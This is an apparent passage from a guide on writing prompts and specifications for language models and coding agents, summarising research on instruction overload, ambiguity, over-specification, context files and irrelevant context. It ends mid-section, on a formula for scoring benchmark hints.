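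The two tests disagree so sharply because they use different instructions and different scores. A required word stays in the text once included, whatever the model writes next, but every added sentence can break an exact word count. In Vasileva's results, success rates fell twice as fast for instructions about structure as for those about words, and barely fell for a ban on a particular word. Vasileva also counted an answer as successful only if it met every instruction, while Arize counted the share of required words included. With eight instructions, the models met each one 41% of the time on average but all eight in only 5.7% of answers.

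Failures were also nearly independent, so removing an awkward pair of instructions helped little. The effect can be uneven. In an older paper, *When Instructions Multiply* (2025), Claude 3.5 kept its lines of code within a length limit 97% of the time when that was the only style rule, but only 2% of the time when it came with five others.

*Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) used a milder mixture of requirements. Each prompt asked for a short essay under five fixed rules, including a word-count range and an exact closing sentence, plus a growing list of words to include or avoid. The table gives the share of essays that met every rule.

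| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8% | 75.0% | 23.8% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9% | 82.5% | 31.2% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0% | 59.4% | 11.9% | 0% |

These figures are compatible with a high success rate on each rule. If Sonnet 5's misses were independent, it would have to follow each rule about 96.5% of the time to meet all 40 in 23.8% of essays, which is an average of between one and two misses per essay. Whether that is enough depends on the use. A reader may not mind one missing word in a report, but a file that breaks one of 40 rules may be useless to the program that reads it.

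Contradictions between instructions cause some of the failures on long lists. Anand and Chattaraj (2026), in *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, combined up to 20 instructions at random. Models followed a single instruction about 96% of the time, but when given 20, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed 60% of them and GPT-5-mini followed 20%. In one prompt with eight instructions, GPT-5-mini wrote its answer in JSON, a data format for programs to read, and this broke four of the other instructions, including one for a section heading, which JSON has no place for.

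In one study, researchers drew instructions from a pool of 22 that included 15 logically contradictory pairs, so nearly every list of 20 contained a contradiction. A consistent prompt should do better, but about 12% of the compatible pairs also failed more often than their separate success rates predicted. Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy (2025), in *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale*, likewise found that growing tension between instructions was an important reason why models follow fewer of them as lists get longer.

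Anand and Chattaraj also had a model rewrite the list once, grouping related instructions and noting which take priority when they conflict. This raised GPT-5-mini's success rate by 11 points on lists of 8 to 20 instructions but did not reliably help Sonnet 4.6. Writers can resolve such conflicts themselves by removing one of the instructions or saying which has priority.

Smaller models need shorter lists. In *Degradation of Language Models under Controlled Load*, Kutomanov (2026) had seven models, most of them small, copy meaningless text while replacing certain words according to a list of rules. The list length at which a model applied the rules correctly half the time ranged from 10 to 36 rules, depending on the model. Copying long text is an unusual task, but the wide range among models shows why a single limit, such as "no more than 20 instructions", would be misleading.

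### A rule for choosing

OpenAI and Anthropic now recommend shorter prompts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* advises users to describe the outcome, the constraints and the available evidence, and not to copy every instruction from prompts written for older models. According to Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models*, the company removed more than 80% of the standing instructions in its coding agent, Claude Code, for models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations.

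This supports cutting general guidance, but it is little evidence for cutting the details of a particular job. Standing instructions apply to many requests, so they cannot cover what one customer's invoice must contain. A newer model may need less advice on how to write good code, but it still must be given any private rule that appears nowhere in its material.

The evidence suggests stating a requirement if it is conditional, unusual or harmful to get wrong, and testing before dropping any others. For the travel adviser, the visa reminder should go in the prompt, because it applies only to some trips and leaving it out can cause real problems for the traveler. A friendly tone applies to every answer and a lapse does little harm, so that instruction is a candidate for removal.

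To test whether a requirement can be left out, the writer removes it from the prompt and checks the answers to requests where it applies. If the model would break the requirement 5% of the time, the writer needs 59 answers for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. Five good answers are therefore weak evidence, and a requirement is usually worth keeping if breaking it would have serious consequences, even if the model has never been seen to break it. Someone writing a single request has little reason to run such tests. Most requests have fewer than ten requirements, and Sonnet 5 met all ten of Eliav's in 94% of essays, so stating a requirement that may not be needed does little harm unless it calls for exact counting.

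Developers who reuse a prompt should keep a list of all their requirements, including those left out of the prompt. Yang and colleagues recommend checking answers against the full list whenever the model or the prompt changes, then choosing again which requirements to state. With a new model, some stated requirements may become redundant, while others that were always met by default may need to be stated.

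## Writing the statement

After choosing the requirements, a writer needs to word them so that each has only one meaning. For coding requests, OpenAI's *Best practices* recommends four parts: the goal, the context, the constraints, and what must be true when the work is done. Many other requests also need an output format and examples. Loweimi and colleagues advise adding parts as the stakes rise. A familiar task that is easy to undo needs only a direct request, while a prompt that people will reuse needs context, constraints and success criteria. A prompt for a model that can act on files or other systems also needs limits on the model's actions and a rule for when to stop.

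### The parts in drafting order

The statement begins with the goal, whose verb should match what the user wants done. According to Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, if a user asks "can you suggest some changes to improve this function?", Claude will sometimes only suggest them, even when the user wanted the function changed. For the same problem, OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* gives developers a standing instruction that tells the model to treat phrases such as "can you" and "help me" as requests to do the work. A user can avoid the problem by writing "change this function".

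The purpose, or why the user wants the result, can settle points the writer never thought to list. Anthropic gives the example of a rule that bans ellipses. Without a reason, the rule covers only one punctuation mark. If the writer adds that a text-to-speech engine will read the answer aloud, a model can also avoid tables and web addresses, which sound just as bad.

The facts and inputs come next. Without them, the model answers a more general question than the user's. In an example from Google's *Prompt design strategies*, a user asks how to fix a router whose yellow light is blinking slowly, and the model suggests generic steps such as restarting it. When the prompt includes the relevant part of the troubleshooting guide, the model's answer is to check the Ethernet cable. A fast yellow blink means something else in that guide, so "slowly" matters only to a reader who has the guide. Loweimi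 and colleagues suggest adding a fact only if it changes the answer, limits the work or helps to check the result.

Constraints rule out answers that would meet the goal in an unacceptable way. For an agent, they also define which actions a request authorises. Under a sample policy in OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6*, a request to review something does not permit changes, a request to fix something permits local edits and tests, and purchases or destructive actions need confirmation. Without such a policy, how far to go is left to the model. Vague constraints leave almost as much open. OpenAI considers "friendly" ambiguous and recommends describing the specific behaviour wanted, such as when to acknowledge a problem and whether to add a sign-off.

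If the writer doesn't specify the output format, the model picks one. In another of Google's examples, the model turned the order "A burger and a drink" into data with an entry for every item on the menu, including a zero for fries. That format is sensible, but a restaurant with a long menu would want only the items ordered. Similarly, a model told only to be brief may cut a warning that the reader needed. OpenAI's solution is to specify what a short answer must keep, such as the supporting evidence and any serious caveat, and what it can drop.

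Examples show a pattern that is tedious to describe. Google fixed the restaurant's format by adding one sample order with its correct output, which left out the items nobody had ordered. Anthropic advises varying the examples, because a model can copy something they share by accident. An example can also be existing work. Anthropic's *A field guide to Claude Fable 5* calls source code the best reference for a feature that is hard to describe, and Anthropic has found that a web-page mock-up generally gives better results than a description or screenshot of the design.

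The last part of the statement is a check that shows the work is done. Without one, an agent has to judge for itself when to stop, and code that runs may still do the wrong thing. The check matters even more in Codex's Goal mode, where the agent works towards one objective over many steps. OpenAI's *Prompting* explains that the goal text serves as both the starting prompt and the completion criteria; a vague goal therefore also leaves the agent unsure when to stop. A good check is something the model can carry out itself, such as a test command.

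### Three ways to misread a sentence

A statement can contain every part and still be ambiguous. Researchers studying software requirements have identified three sources of misreading as the most consequential, and Al-Haque and Johnson used them to choose which grammatical features to measure.

The first is coordination, or which items a conjunction joins. In "Delete old invoices and receipts", "old" may describe both the invoices and the receipts, or only the invoices. Splitting the sentence and replacing "old" with a number makes the instruction clear: "Delete all receipts. Delete invoices only if they are more than seven years old."

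The second is attachment, or what a modifier belongs to. "Send a reminder to the customers with the discount code" could mean that the reminder contains the code or that only customers who have the code should get one. The writer can turn the modifier into its own clause: "Send every customer a reminder that contains the discount code."

A problem statement can also be unclear about what a pronoun refers to. Given the instruction "If a file in the archive is damaged, delete it", a model could delete the whole archive. Repeating the noun makes the meaning clear: "If a file in the archive is damaged, delete that file and keep the rest of the archive."

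These faults probably matter less often than missing facts, because a reader can usually work out the intended meaning from context. Among Al-Haque and Johnson's tasks of average difficulty, the number of pronouns per sentence was one of the five strongest influences on the predicted chance of success in 11% of tasks, long chains of conjunctions in 10%, and words competing to attach to the same phrase in 9%. In one task that the agent failed, dense prepositional phrases lowered that prediction by about four percentage points.

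Writers rarely notice their own ambiguities because they know what they meant. Anthropic suggests showing the prompt to a colleague who knows little about the task and asking them to follow it. If the colleague is confused, the model will be too. A colleague who is sure of the wrong meaning will not look confused, so it is better to ask what they would produce.

### One request with sixteen readings

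The request "Remove the duplicates from this list of email addresses" leaves at least four yes-or-no questions open, although it looks complete. Do addresses that differ only in capital letters count as the same? Should the result keep the original order? Should blank entries be removed? Should the original list stay unchanged? Four such questions allow 2⁴ = 16 readings, and each one the statement answers halves that number.

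| Line added to the request | Readings left |
|---|---|
| None | 16 |
| Treat addresses that differ only in capital letters as the same. | 8 |
| Keep the original order. | 4 |
| Drop blank entries. | 2 |
| Return a new list and leave the original unchanged. | 1 |

Suppose the list has seven entries: zoe@example.org, Ana@example.org, a blank, ana@example.org, max@example.org, another blank, and zoe@example.org again. The 16 readings produce only eight different results, because the returned list does not show whether the original has changed. On a list in alphabetical order with no capitals or blanks, all eight results would be identical, so a trial on clean data would not reveal the problem.

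The usual one-line Python solution keeps the original order and returns a new list, but it treats "Ana" and "ana" as different and keeps one of the blanks, so it would return five entries. If the user sent a newsletter to this list, Ana would get it twice.

Stating the purpose helps here. "I want to send each person one newsletter" suggests that capital letters don't matter and that blanks are useless, which settles two of the four questions. It doesn't cover the order or the original list.

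Answering one question can also raise another. Once "Ana" and "ana" count as the same address, the program has to keep one of the two spellings, and a fifth line is needed to say which. The finished statement could read:

> Remove the duplicates from this list of email addresses, so that I can send each person one newsletter. Treat addresses that differ only in capital letters as the same, and keep the first copy of each, spelled as it is. Keep the original order and drop blank entries. Return a new list and leave the original unchanged. For the seven entries above, the result should be zoe@example.org, Ana@example.org, max@example.org.

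The last sentence is both an example and an acceptance test. It rules out every wrong reading except a change to the original list, which needs a separate test. The example needs the third address because a result with only Zoe and Ana would also fit reverse alphabetical order.

More questions remain, such as how to handle stray spaces around an address. A writer can stop adding detail when every remaining interpretation of the statement gives acceptable results on the data at hand.

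### A small test of a checklist

Ghosh's *Less Back-and-Forth* (2026) tested whether a short checklist improves everyday requests. The checklist covered a role or rules for the model, the context, and the answer format. The study compared raw prompts such as "Plan a vacation in Europe" with versions rewritten from the checklist, and with versions that told the model to ask three questions first. It ran four tasks twice on each of ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, for 24 trials per condition. The researchers scored every answer out of 8 for completion, correctness, compliance and clarity.

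| Task | Raw prompt | Questions first | Checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 4.67 | 5.50 | 7.83 |
| Planning | 5.50 | 6.50 | 7.17 |
| Summarising | 6.00 | 7.67 | 7.67 |
| Explaining | 6.50 | 7.00 | 7.33 |
| Mean | 5.67 | 6.67 | 7.50 |

The checklist prompt scored higher than the raw one in 20 of the 24 pairs and lower in three. The result is consistent for a small study, but the researchers designed their own rubric and knew which prompt had produced each answer, and a single operator ran each model's trials.

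The checklist prompts contained more information as well as more structure. The raw coding prompt was "Generate code for user input", while the rewritten one asked for a program that checks whether a string is a palindrome, ignoring spaces and capitalization. A model could not have guessed that task from the raw prompt, so the gain of 3.16 points on coding mostly reflects the added information. Ghosh did not test the three parts of the checklist separately.

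Checklist prompts also used fewer tokens in total, 683 on average against 962, because the answers were shorter. About four-fifths of the difference came from two coding trials in which a model answered the raw prompt at great length, so it may not hold for other tasks.

### What the developers of the models now advise

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all tell users to state the outcome, the constraints and the output format, and to supply background that the model wouldn't otherwise have. For long material, Anthropic recommends putting documents near the top of the prompt, above the question, and Google's *Gemini 3 prompting guide* also recommends putting the question at the end, after the data.

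The newer guides give more space to what to leave out, starting with repetition. OpenAI tested shorter standing instructions on a sample of its own coding-agent tasks and found that scores rose by roughly 10–15% while total tokens fell by 41–66%. It recommends stating each instruction once, then removing one group of instructions at a time and rerunning the same tests after each removal. OpenAI describes its figures as directional and has not published its tests.

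All three companies also advise against scripting the model's reasoning. Anthropic has found that the instruction "think thoroughly" often works better than a handwritten step-by-step plan. Google's *Thinking prompting guide* recommends beginning with general instructions that describe the preferred outcome. OpenAI writes that GPT-5.6 often doesn't need every step prescribed, but still needs domain context, hard constraints, approval boundaries and success criteria. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.5* recommends starting from the smallest prompt that preserves what the product has to do. Google gives similar advice for Gemini 3, quoted in Tom's Guide's *You're prompting Gemini 3 wrong according to Google's new user guide*: "Be concise in your input prompts."

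Emphasis may also be worth removing. Developers used to write "CRITICAL: You MUST use this tool" because older models didn't follow milder wording. Anthropic now recommends plain wording because the old phrasing can make Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 use a tool when they shouldn't.

Conflicting instructions also cause more problems when a model follows instructions more closely. OpenAI warns that unclear or conflicting guidance in a file can cause GPT-6 Astra to pause and stop work early, and it recommends stating which source takes priority. Anthropic found both "leave documentation as appropriate" and "DO NOT add comments" in a single request to its own coding agent. The company replaced its detailed rules on comments with an instruction to match the surrounding code.

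The companies disagree most about examples. Google recommends always including them and dropping instructions that clear examples make unnecessary. Anthropic's general guide also calls them one of the most reliable ways to control format and tone, but a July 2026 Anthropic post reports that examples of how to use a tool limit the newest models to a narrow range of approaches. OpenAI advises keeping an example if it encodes a product requirement or corrects a measured fault. The advice is easier to reconcile by considering the user's purpose. An example helps when every answer should look like it, as in the restaurant's data format, but can get in the way when the user wants the model to find its own method.

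Such advice goes out of date quickly. Anthropic publishes nine guides for particular models or pairs of models, and warns that a technique measured on one model needs testing before use on another. For instance, it recommends asking a model to check its answer against stated criteria before finishing, but tells users of Opus 5 to remove that instruction because that model already checks its work and would check it again.

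### One specification for several agents

If models differ this much in how they follow instructions, a specification that works for one agent may not work for another. In *Specification Portability Across LLM Development Agents*, Grynets, Ilchuk and colleagues (2026) tested this by having agents build a program that converts database scripts from Oracle's dialect of SQL, the standard database language, to PostgreSQL's. Amazon's Kiro, Google's Gemini and GitHub's Copilot each wrote a specification, and the researchers then gave some agents another agent's specification. They ran the finished converters on 1,802 scripts. The table gives the share of converted scripts that were valid SQL.

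| Agent that built the converter | Its own specification | Kiro's specification | Gemini's specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kiro | 33.7% | – | 43.5% |
| Gemini | 45.5% | 0%, then 2.3% when repeated | – |
| Copilot | 43.5% | 43.4% | 63.0% |

Gemini failed almost completely with Kiro's specification, while Copilot did as well with it as with its own. Length did not predict quality. Kiro's specification had about 1,597 lines and Gemini's about 193, but Kiro did better with Gemini's.

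When Gemini first rewrote Kiro's specification in its own preferred form, its share of valid SQL rose to 43.6%. The information came from the same source, so the problem was probably how Kiro had presented it. When Copilot did the same, its share fell to 14.1%.

These results show that a specification can fail with a new agent, but not how often. Each figure describes one program, so a single bug can spoil all 1,802 scripts. The researchers repeated only the combination that had failed, and its two runs were very different. They scored 0.68 and 0.035 on a measure of word overlap with the correct scripts that runs from 0 to 1. The agents' results varied widely even with their own specifications. Copilot's share of valid SQL was 73.0% after tuning, but 43.5% in the run shown in the table. A team that changes agents should therefore rerun its acceptance tests, and if they fail, it can try having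 the new agent rewrite the specification.

### Statements with only one meaning

A writer can remove ambiguity by using a formal language. In Lean, a language for mathematics, a statement has exactly one meaning. A computer can check whether a proof establishes the statement, but not whether the statement is the question someone meant to ask. In Lean, 3 − 5 equals 0 for natural numbers, and the standard mathematical library defines division by zero as zero, so a carelessly written statement can be true for a reason nobody intended.

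The problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős, which the Erdős Problems website collects, offer documented cases. Problem 124 starts from a set of whole numbers, called bases, that are all at least 3 and satisfy

1/(d₁ − 1) + 1/(d₂ − 1) + … + 1/(dᵣ − 1) ≥ 1.

The bases 3, 4 and 7 qualify, because 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. The question is whether every large enough whole number is a sum of powers of the bases, using each power of each base at most once. Burr, Erdős, Graham and Li asked this in 1996 for bases with no common factor, and did not count 1 as a power. When Erdős later restated the problem, he left out the condition on common factors and did not make clear whether 1 counted.

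In November 2025 Aristotle, a theorem-proving system from the company Harmonic, proved a Lean version in which 1 counts as a power. That version has a short proof. Suppose all the powers are listed in order of size, and *x* is one of them. The powers of a base *d* that are smaller than *x* add up to at least (*x* − 1)/(*d* − 1), so across all the bases the smaller powers add up to at least *x* − 1. Each power is therefore at most one more than the sum of the smaller ones, which is enough to reach every whole number. Without the 1s, the sum falls slightly short and the argument fails. The proof was correct, but it left the 1996 question open.

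Problem 728 had a similar fault. It asks for whole numbers *a*, *b* and *n* such that *a*!*b*! divides *n*!(*a* + *b* − *n*)!, where *a* and *b* are each at least a fixed fraction of *n* and *a* + *b* exceeds *n* by more than a multiple of log *n*. In the version the website first listed, *a* = *b* = *n* was a solution, because both expressions then equal *n*!*n*!. The intended question also limits how far *a* + *b* can exceed *n*, and Aristotle and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 proved that version in January 2026. Trying a few extreme values by hand exposes this kind of fault before anyone attempts a proof.

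## When extra detail makes answers worse

Over-specification is detail that makes an answer worse. Long lists of requirements do this by giving the model too much to attend to at once, but a single added line can also do it by suggesting the wrong method, creating extra work or contradicting a fact the model needs.

### Details that suggest the wrong solution

Akli, Cordy and colleagues (2026), in *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness*, tested how making programming problems less precise affects models' answers. They used GPT-5-mini to replace exact words and names with vaguer ones, delete one constraint, or add typing errors. Ten models, from small open ones to GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, then attempted each version once at temperature zero.

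The problems came from two sets. HumanEval has 164 short tasks, each with a function name and a brief description. The 1,055 competition problems from LiveCodeBench have a long description, input limits, format rules and worked examples. In the table, a newly solved problem is one that a model failed with the original statement and passed with the altered one, and a newly failed problem is the reverse.

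| Alteration | HumanEval: change in problems solved | HumanEval: newly solved per newly failed | LiveCodeBench: change in problems solved | LiveCodeBench: newly solved per newly failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaguer words | −7.1 points | 0.40 | −0.2 points | 0.99 |
| One constraint deleted | −11.8 points | 0.20 | −0.9 points | 0.89 |

Vaguer wording broke five programs for every two it repaired on HumanEval, while on LiveCodeBench the gains and losses balanced. When a constraint was deleted on LiveCodeBench, the ratio of newly solved to newly failed problems averaged 0.89 across the ten models. That average understates the harm because two weak models that solved few problems raise it. With all ten models' results pooled, 294 problems were newly solved and 387 newly failed, a ratio of 0.76.

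One of the newly solved problems shows how a true statement can mislead. Roads of given lengths connect a number of cities, with only one route between any two, and the program has to find the shortest journey that visits them all. A traveller who returned home would use every road twice. Since there is no need to return, the best journey starts and ends at the two cities that are farthest apart, and so covers the route between them only once:

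shortest journey = 2 × (total length of the roads) − (longest route between two cities)

In the sample, the roads total 9 and the longest route is 7, so the answer is 2 × 9 − 7 = 11. Three roads of lengths 2, 3 and 4 that meet in one city would give these figures. With the original statement, the model subtracted the longest single road, 4, instead of the longest route and got 14. This method is right only when there are two cities.

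The original statement limited each road's length to 10⁹, and a note in the sample warned about overflow, which happens when a number is too large for the space a program reserves for it. When the researchers deleted the limit, the model looked for the longest route and passed the tests. They suggest that the limit and the warning together had prompted the model to use a memorised shortcut. The limit was no use because the programs were in Python, which handles whole numbers of any size.

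A single word can also make an answer worse. In one problem, countries exchange currencies in a chain. A model worked backwards from the last country and missed some of the exchanges. With "resource" in place of "currency", it worked forwards and got the right answer.

The researchers also examined all 54 problems that Claude Sonnet 4 solved only after a line was deleted. In 21 of them, the deleted line seemed to have led the model to read its input in the wrong format, and in 19 it seemed to have suggested the wrong algorithm. The researchers came up with these explanations after the fact and did not test the cues separately.

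To find statements that mislead models in general, the researchers counted the problems that at least two models newly solved. Vaguer wording produced 69 such problems, but at least one other model newly failed 36 of them. The remaining 33, plus 14 from deleted constraints, are the 47 problems that the paper elsewhere describes as improving consistently.

Even these figures may be due in large part to chance. If each model's newly solved problems were spread randomly over the 1,055, about 58 would be newly solved by two or more models after vaguer wording, and about 31 after a deletion. The actual counts were 69 and 27. Three or more models newly solved 15 problems after vaguer wording, compared with about 6 expected by chance, so a few statements probably did mislead several models.

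### Giving the same information in more than one form

Akli and colleagues attribute the small net losses on LiveCodeBench to redundancy. When a statement gives a rule in its description, its input limits and its examples, removing the rule from one place leaves it in the others. One problem asks for the smallest sum of *n* distinct positive integers, no two of which add up to *k*. The altered version asks only for "integers", but keeps the example in which *n* is 5, *k* is 4 and the answer is 18.

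A model can recover the missing words from that example. If numbers could repeat, five 1s would give a sum of 5, and if they could be negative, there would be no smallest sum. The answer 18 fits 1 + 2 + 4 + 5 + 6, which are distinct and positive. The researchers also found that 30% to 50% of the models' attention went to the examples and format rules in LiveCodeBench. Attention measures how strongly each part of the text influences the next word.

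But redundancy explains only part of the difference between the two sets. By the paper's counts, deleting a constraint made the models fail about 20% of the HumanEval problems they had previously solved and about 15% of the LiveCodeBench ones. Vaguer wording made them fail about 16% and 17%, respectively. On LiveCodeBench, newly solved problems offset these losses, mainly because the models had solved only about a quarter of the problems at first, which left many more that they might solve after a change in wording.

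The sets also differ in difficulty, and some HumanEval problems appear in models' training text, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of redundancy. Still, a worked example that restates a rule takes little effort to write and protects against an omission in the prose. This is compatible with OpenAI's advice to state each instruction once, because an example adds a way to check the rule, which a repeated sentence doesn't. The example and the rule have to agree, or the problem statement will contain a contradiction.

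### Standing files for coding agents

Developers often keep a file named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md in a project's folder, with an overview of the code, the commands to use and the team's conventions. A coding agent receives these details at the start of every task. More than 60,000 public projects have such a file, and the companies that make agents recommend having one.

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these files help. The researchers used 300 established tasks from popular Python projects and built 138 new ones from 12 lesser-known projects whose developers had already written a file. Four agents attempted each task once without a file and once with a model-generated file. They also attempted the new tasks with the developers' own file. The table gives the share of the new tasks that each agent solved.

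| Model behind the agent | No file | Model-written file | Developers' file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73.2% | 65.2% | 70.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.2% | 68.1% | 68.1% |
| GPT-5.1 mini | 54.3% | 50.7% | 55.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-Coder | 45.7% | 47.1% | 53.6% |

On average, the model-written files lowered success by about 2 points and the developers' files raised it by 2.4, but neither difference was statistically significant. On the 300 established tasks, the model-written files changed success by half a point. They raised costs by 20% on those tasks and 23% on the new ones, and the developers' files raised costs by about 19%.

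The agents followed the files. When a file mentioned uv, a tool for managing Python software, they used it 1.6 times per task, compared with less than once in 100 tasks otherwise. With a file present, they also ran more tests, searched and read more of the code, and generally reasoned for longer, which accounts for the cost. The overviews did not help them reach the relevant files sooner.

Model-written files mostly repeat the project's other documentation. When the researchers deleted that documentation, the model-written files raised success by 2.7 points on average and did better than the developers' files. A file may therefore be worth having in a project with little documentation.

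The task description itself mattered much more. After an agent rewrote the descriptions of the established tasks in a standard, detailed form, GPT-5.2's success rate rose from 57.0% to 70.8%, and Qwen's from 30.3% to 46.9%. The agent was told not to reveal the correct code change but could see it, so some of the gain may come from hints.

*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, July 2026) tested newer models and a different way of delivering the background. Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, and Codex, running GPT-5.5, worked on 15 and 17 tasks, respectively, from three Python projects. They got no context file, the full file in the prompt, or a set of topic pages to consult when needed. Each agent attempted each of its tasks three times under each condition, for 288 valid runs.

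Claude Code succeeded in 53.3% of runs with no file and 55.6% with either the full file or the topic pages. Codex succeeded in 58.8% with no file, 56.9% with the full file and 52.9% with the topic pages. None of these differences was significant, but the study was small. Khatri estimates that detecting a true difference of 10 points would take 120 to 200 tasks.

Khatri then examined the runs that nearly succeeded. In one, the agent knew the rule it had to enforce but connected the check wrongly. In another, it had to renew a login token before the token expired, but instead retried after a failure. A general guide to the project would not have supplied the missing skill. When Khatri reran two of these near misses, the file never made a failing task pass.

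One file did save time. It included a warning that the project's full set of tests takes more than 20 minutes, and Claude Code ran the full set 2.4 times per task with the file in its prompt and 3.7 times without it. The average run time fell from about 45 minutes to 34. The result comes from five tasks, and Codex showed no such gain, but an agent has no quick way to discover how slow the tests are. Khatri also notes that an earlier study by Lulla and colleagues found that agents worked faster with these files.

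Gloaguen and colleagues recommend limiting the file to instructions that agents need and can't find elsewhere, such as unusual conventions. By that rule, the file could include a warning about slow tests but not an overview of the folders.

### Irrelevant text and long prompts

*Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that adding an irrelevant sentence to school arithmetic problems sharply reduced early models' accuracy. Telling the models to ignore irrelevant information helped. *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that models were still sensitive to irrelevant context. Chroma's *Context Rot* tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 4, and found that their performance became less reliable as the input grew, even on simple tasks.

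Current models hold up much better on average. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, put 10,000 tokens of meaningless made-up words in front of questions from four standard tests. They compared 20 answers to each question with the extra text to 20 without it. GPT-5.5's accuracy changed by no more than 0.9 points on any test, and GPT-5.4's by no more than 2.1.

Performance on some individual questions improved or worsened by large amounts that the averages don't show. The table gives results on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. The last column is the average loss on the tenth of questions with the largest losses, after the researchers subtracted an estimate of ordinary run-to-run variation.

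| Model | Change in average accuracy | Loss on the worst-affected tenth |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | +0.3 points | 10.0 points |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | +0.2 points | 15.9 points |
| GPT-5.4 | −2.1 points | 26.2 points |
| Mistral Large 3 | −3.6 points | 47.3 points |

Even 10 tokens of nonsense shifted some answers. The affected questions differed from model to model, and questions that judges had flagged as ambiguous were no more likely to change than others, so clear wording gives no extra protection against irrelevant text. These models answered without first reasoning through the problem. Even a low level of reasoning made GPT-5.4's answers much more stable, although its answers to some questions still got much worse.

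Long irrelevant text also seems to make models reason less. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) placed passages from Shakespeare's plays in front of 400 Olympiad mathematics problems. Qwen3.5-27B reasoned for 43% fewer tokens, and its accuracy fell from 74.5% to 67.8%. Accuracy fell by 2.5 points for Gemini 3 Flash and by almost 10 points for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b.

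The plays did not seem to confuse the models. In the reasoning the researchers read, the model labelled the text irrelevant and moved on. It took almost as long as before to reach a first answer, but then spent about a third less effort checking it. In two models examined more closely, the losses were mainly on medium and hard problems. Prompting the models to guard against the effect had limited success, so cutting the irrelevant text is safer.

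Putting two unrelated problems in one message did even more harm, lowering Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy from 82.8% to 67.0%. Hard problems that don't depend on each other are therefore better asked separately.

In several studies, the kind of extra text matters more than its length. Suppose a problem asks how many loaves a baker sold and adds that three of them were slightly burnt. A model may subtract the three, even though they were sold too. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) compared such misleading clauses with unrelated filler that contained the same number, such as a bus route. The misleading clauses lowered accuracy 1.5 to 2 times as much as this filler did. Filler without a number did not measurably lower accuracy.

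*Lost in the Noise* (2026) likewise found that material resembling the needed information but wrong for the question did the most damage to most of the reasoning models it tested. Average losses ranged from about 9% to nearly 80%. The effect of irrelevant rules also varies by model. In *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026), Qwen3.5-9B made no errors on short logic problems with 128 irrelevant rules added, but the accuracy of the 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 fell to 65% with 64.

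Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, offers a mechanism. A model gives each earlier token a score, and converts the scores into shares of attention. If the needed fact has the score *s*\* and the other tokens have scores *s*ⱼ, the fact's share is

*a*\* = exp(*s*\*) / (exp(*s*\*) + Σ exp(*s*ⱼ)).

For example, if the fact scores 5 and the prompt adds 1,000 unrelated tokens that each score −3, the fact keeps 75% of the attention. Adding two close copies that also score 5 each reduces its share to 30%.

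Liu hid a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in long prompts and asked small open models for the code. With 32,000 tokens of neutral text around the statement, one model still answered correctly at least 96% of the time. When the filler was similar statements about secret codes, the model's accuracy fell to between 11% and 21% at lengths of 8,000 tokens or more. The amount of attention that remained on the fact predicted the errors far better than length did.

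Almost all the harm came from statements that gave the river a different code. Nothing in the prompt showed which code was right, so the contradiction explains many of these failures better than distraction does. The lesson for writers is to remove an outdated price list, or say which one applies, before worrying about the document's length.

Length still matters in long tasks, where a model accumulates its own material. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied four flagship models on searches that take many steps. The models gave up or offered uncertain wrong answers long before reaching the maximum length of text they could handle.

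### Statements that give the solution away

A writer can also add too much by describing the solution along with the requirements. Designers of coding benchmarks face this problem when they add missing details, because they usually take those details from a finished solution. The SWE-Bench Pro experiment described earlier could not separate the effect of function names from the effect of rules about behaviour.

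*Between Spoilers and Guesswork* (2026) separates them, using 68 SWE-Bench Pro problems whose tests depend on new names. The researchers first gave the names alone, then added declarations, which give each function's location and inputs. Next they added a one-sentence description of what the function does, and then a paragraph on its behaviour. A model that could see the correct solution wrote both descriptions. The table gives the share of problems solved.

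| Added to the problem | GPT-5.6 Luna | DeepSeek V4 Flash | MiniMax M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 55.9% | 10.3% | 2.9% |
| Names | 54.4% | 22.1% | 10.3% |
| Declarations | 73.5% | 29.4% | 14.7% |
| Declarations and a sentence | 66.2% | 16.2% | 16.2% |
| Declarations, a sentence and a paragraph | 57.4% | 27.9% | 23.5% |

Declarations helped all three models. Adding the descriptions erased most of GPT-5.6 Luna's gain but helped MiniMax. Each figure comes from one attempt per problem. In a separate test with a different layout, the two descriptions raised DeepSeek's result from 29.4% to 72.1%. The table is therefore weak evidence that descriptions make answers worse, but it shows that they don't reliably help the strongest model.

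One problem asks for a function that detects the language settings of a computer. The declaration gives its name, its file and its two inputs. The full version is 13 times as long and also names the command to run, the settings to prefer and the error to report. The researchers had a model score each kind of detail for necessity (N), meaning how hard it would be to work out without the solution, for disclosure of the solution (D), and for how far it guides the agent's actions (G). They then calculated

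value of a hint = N − max(D, G).

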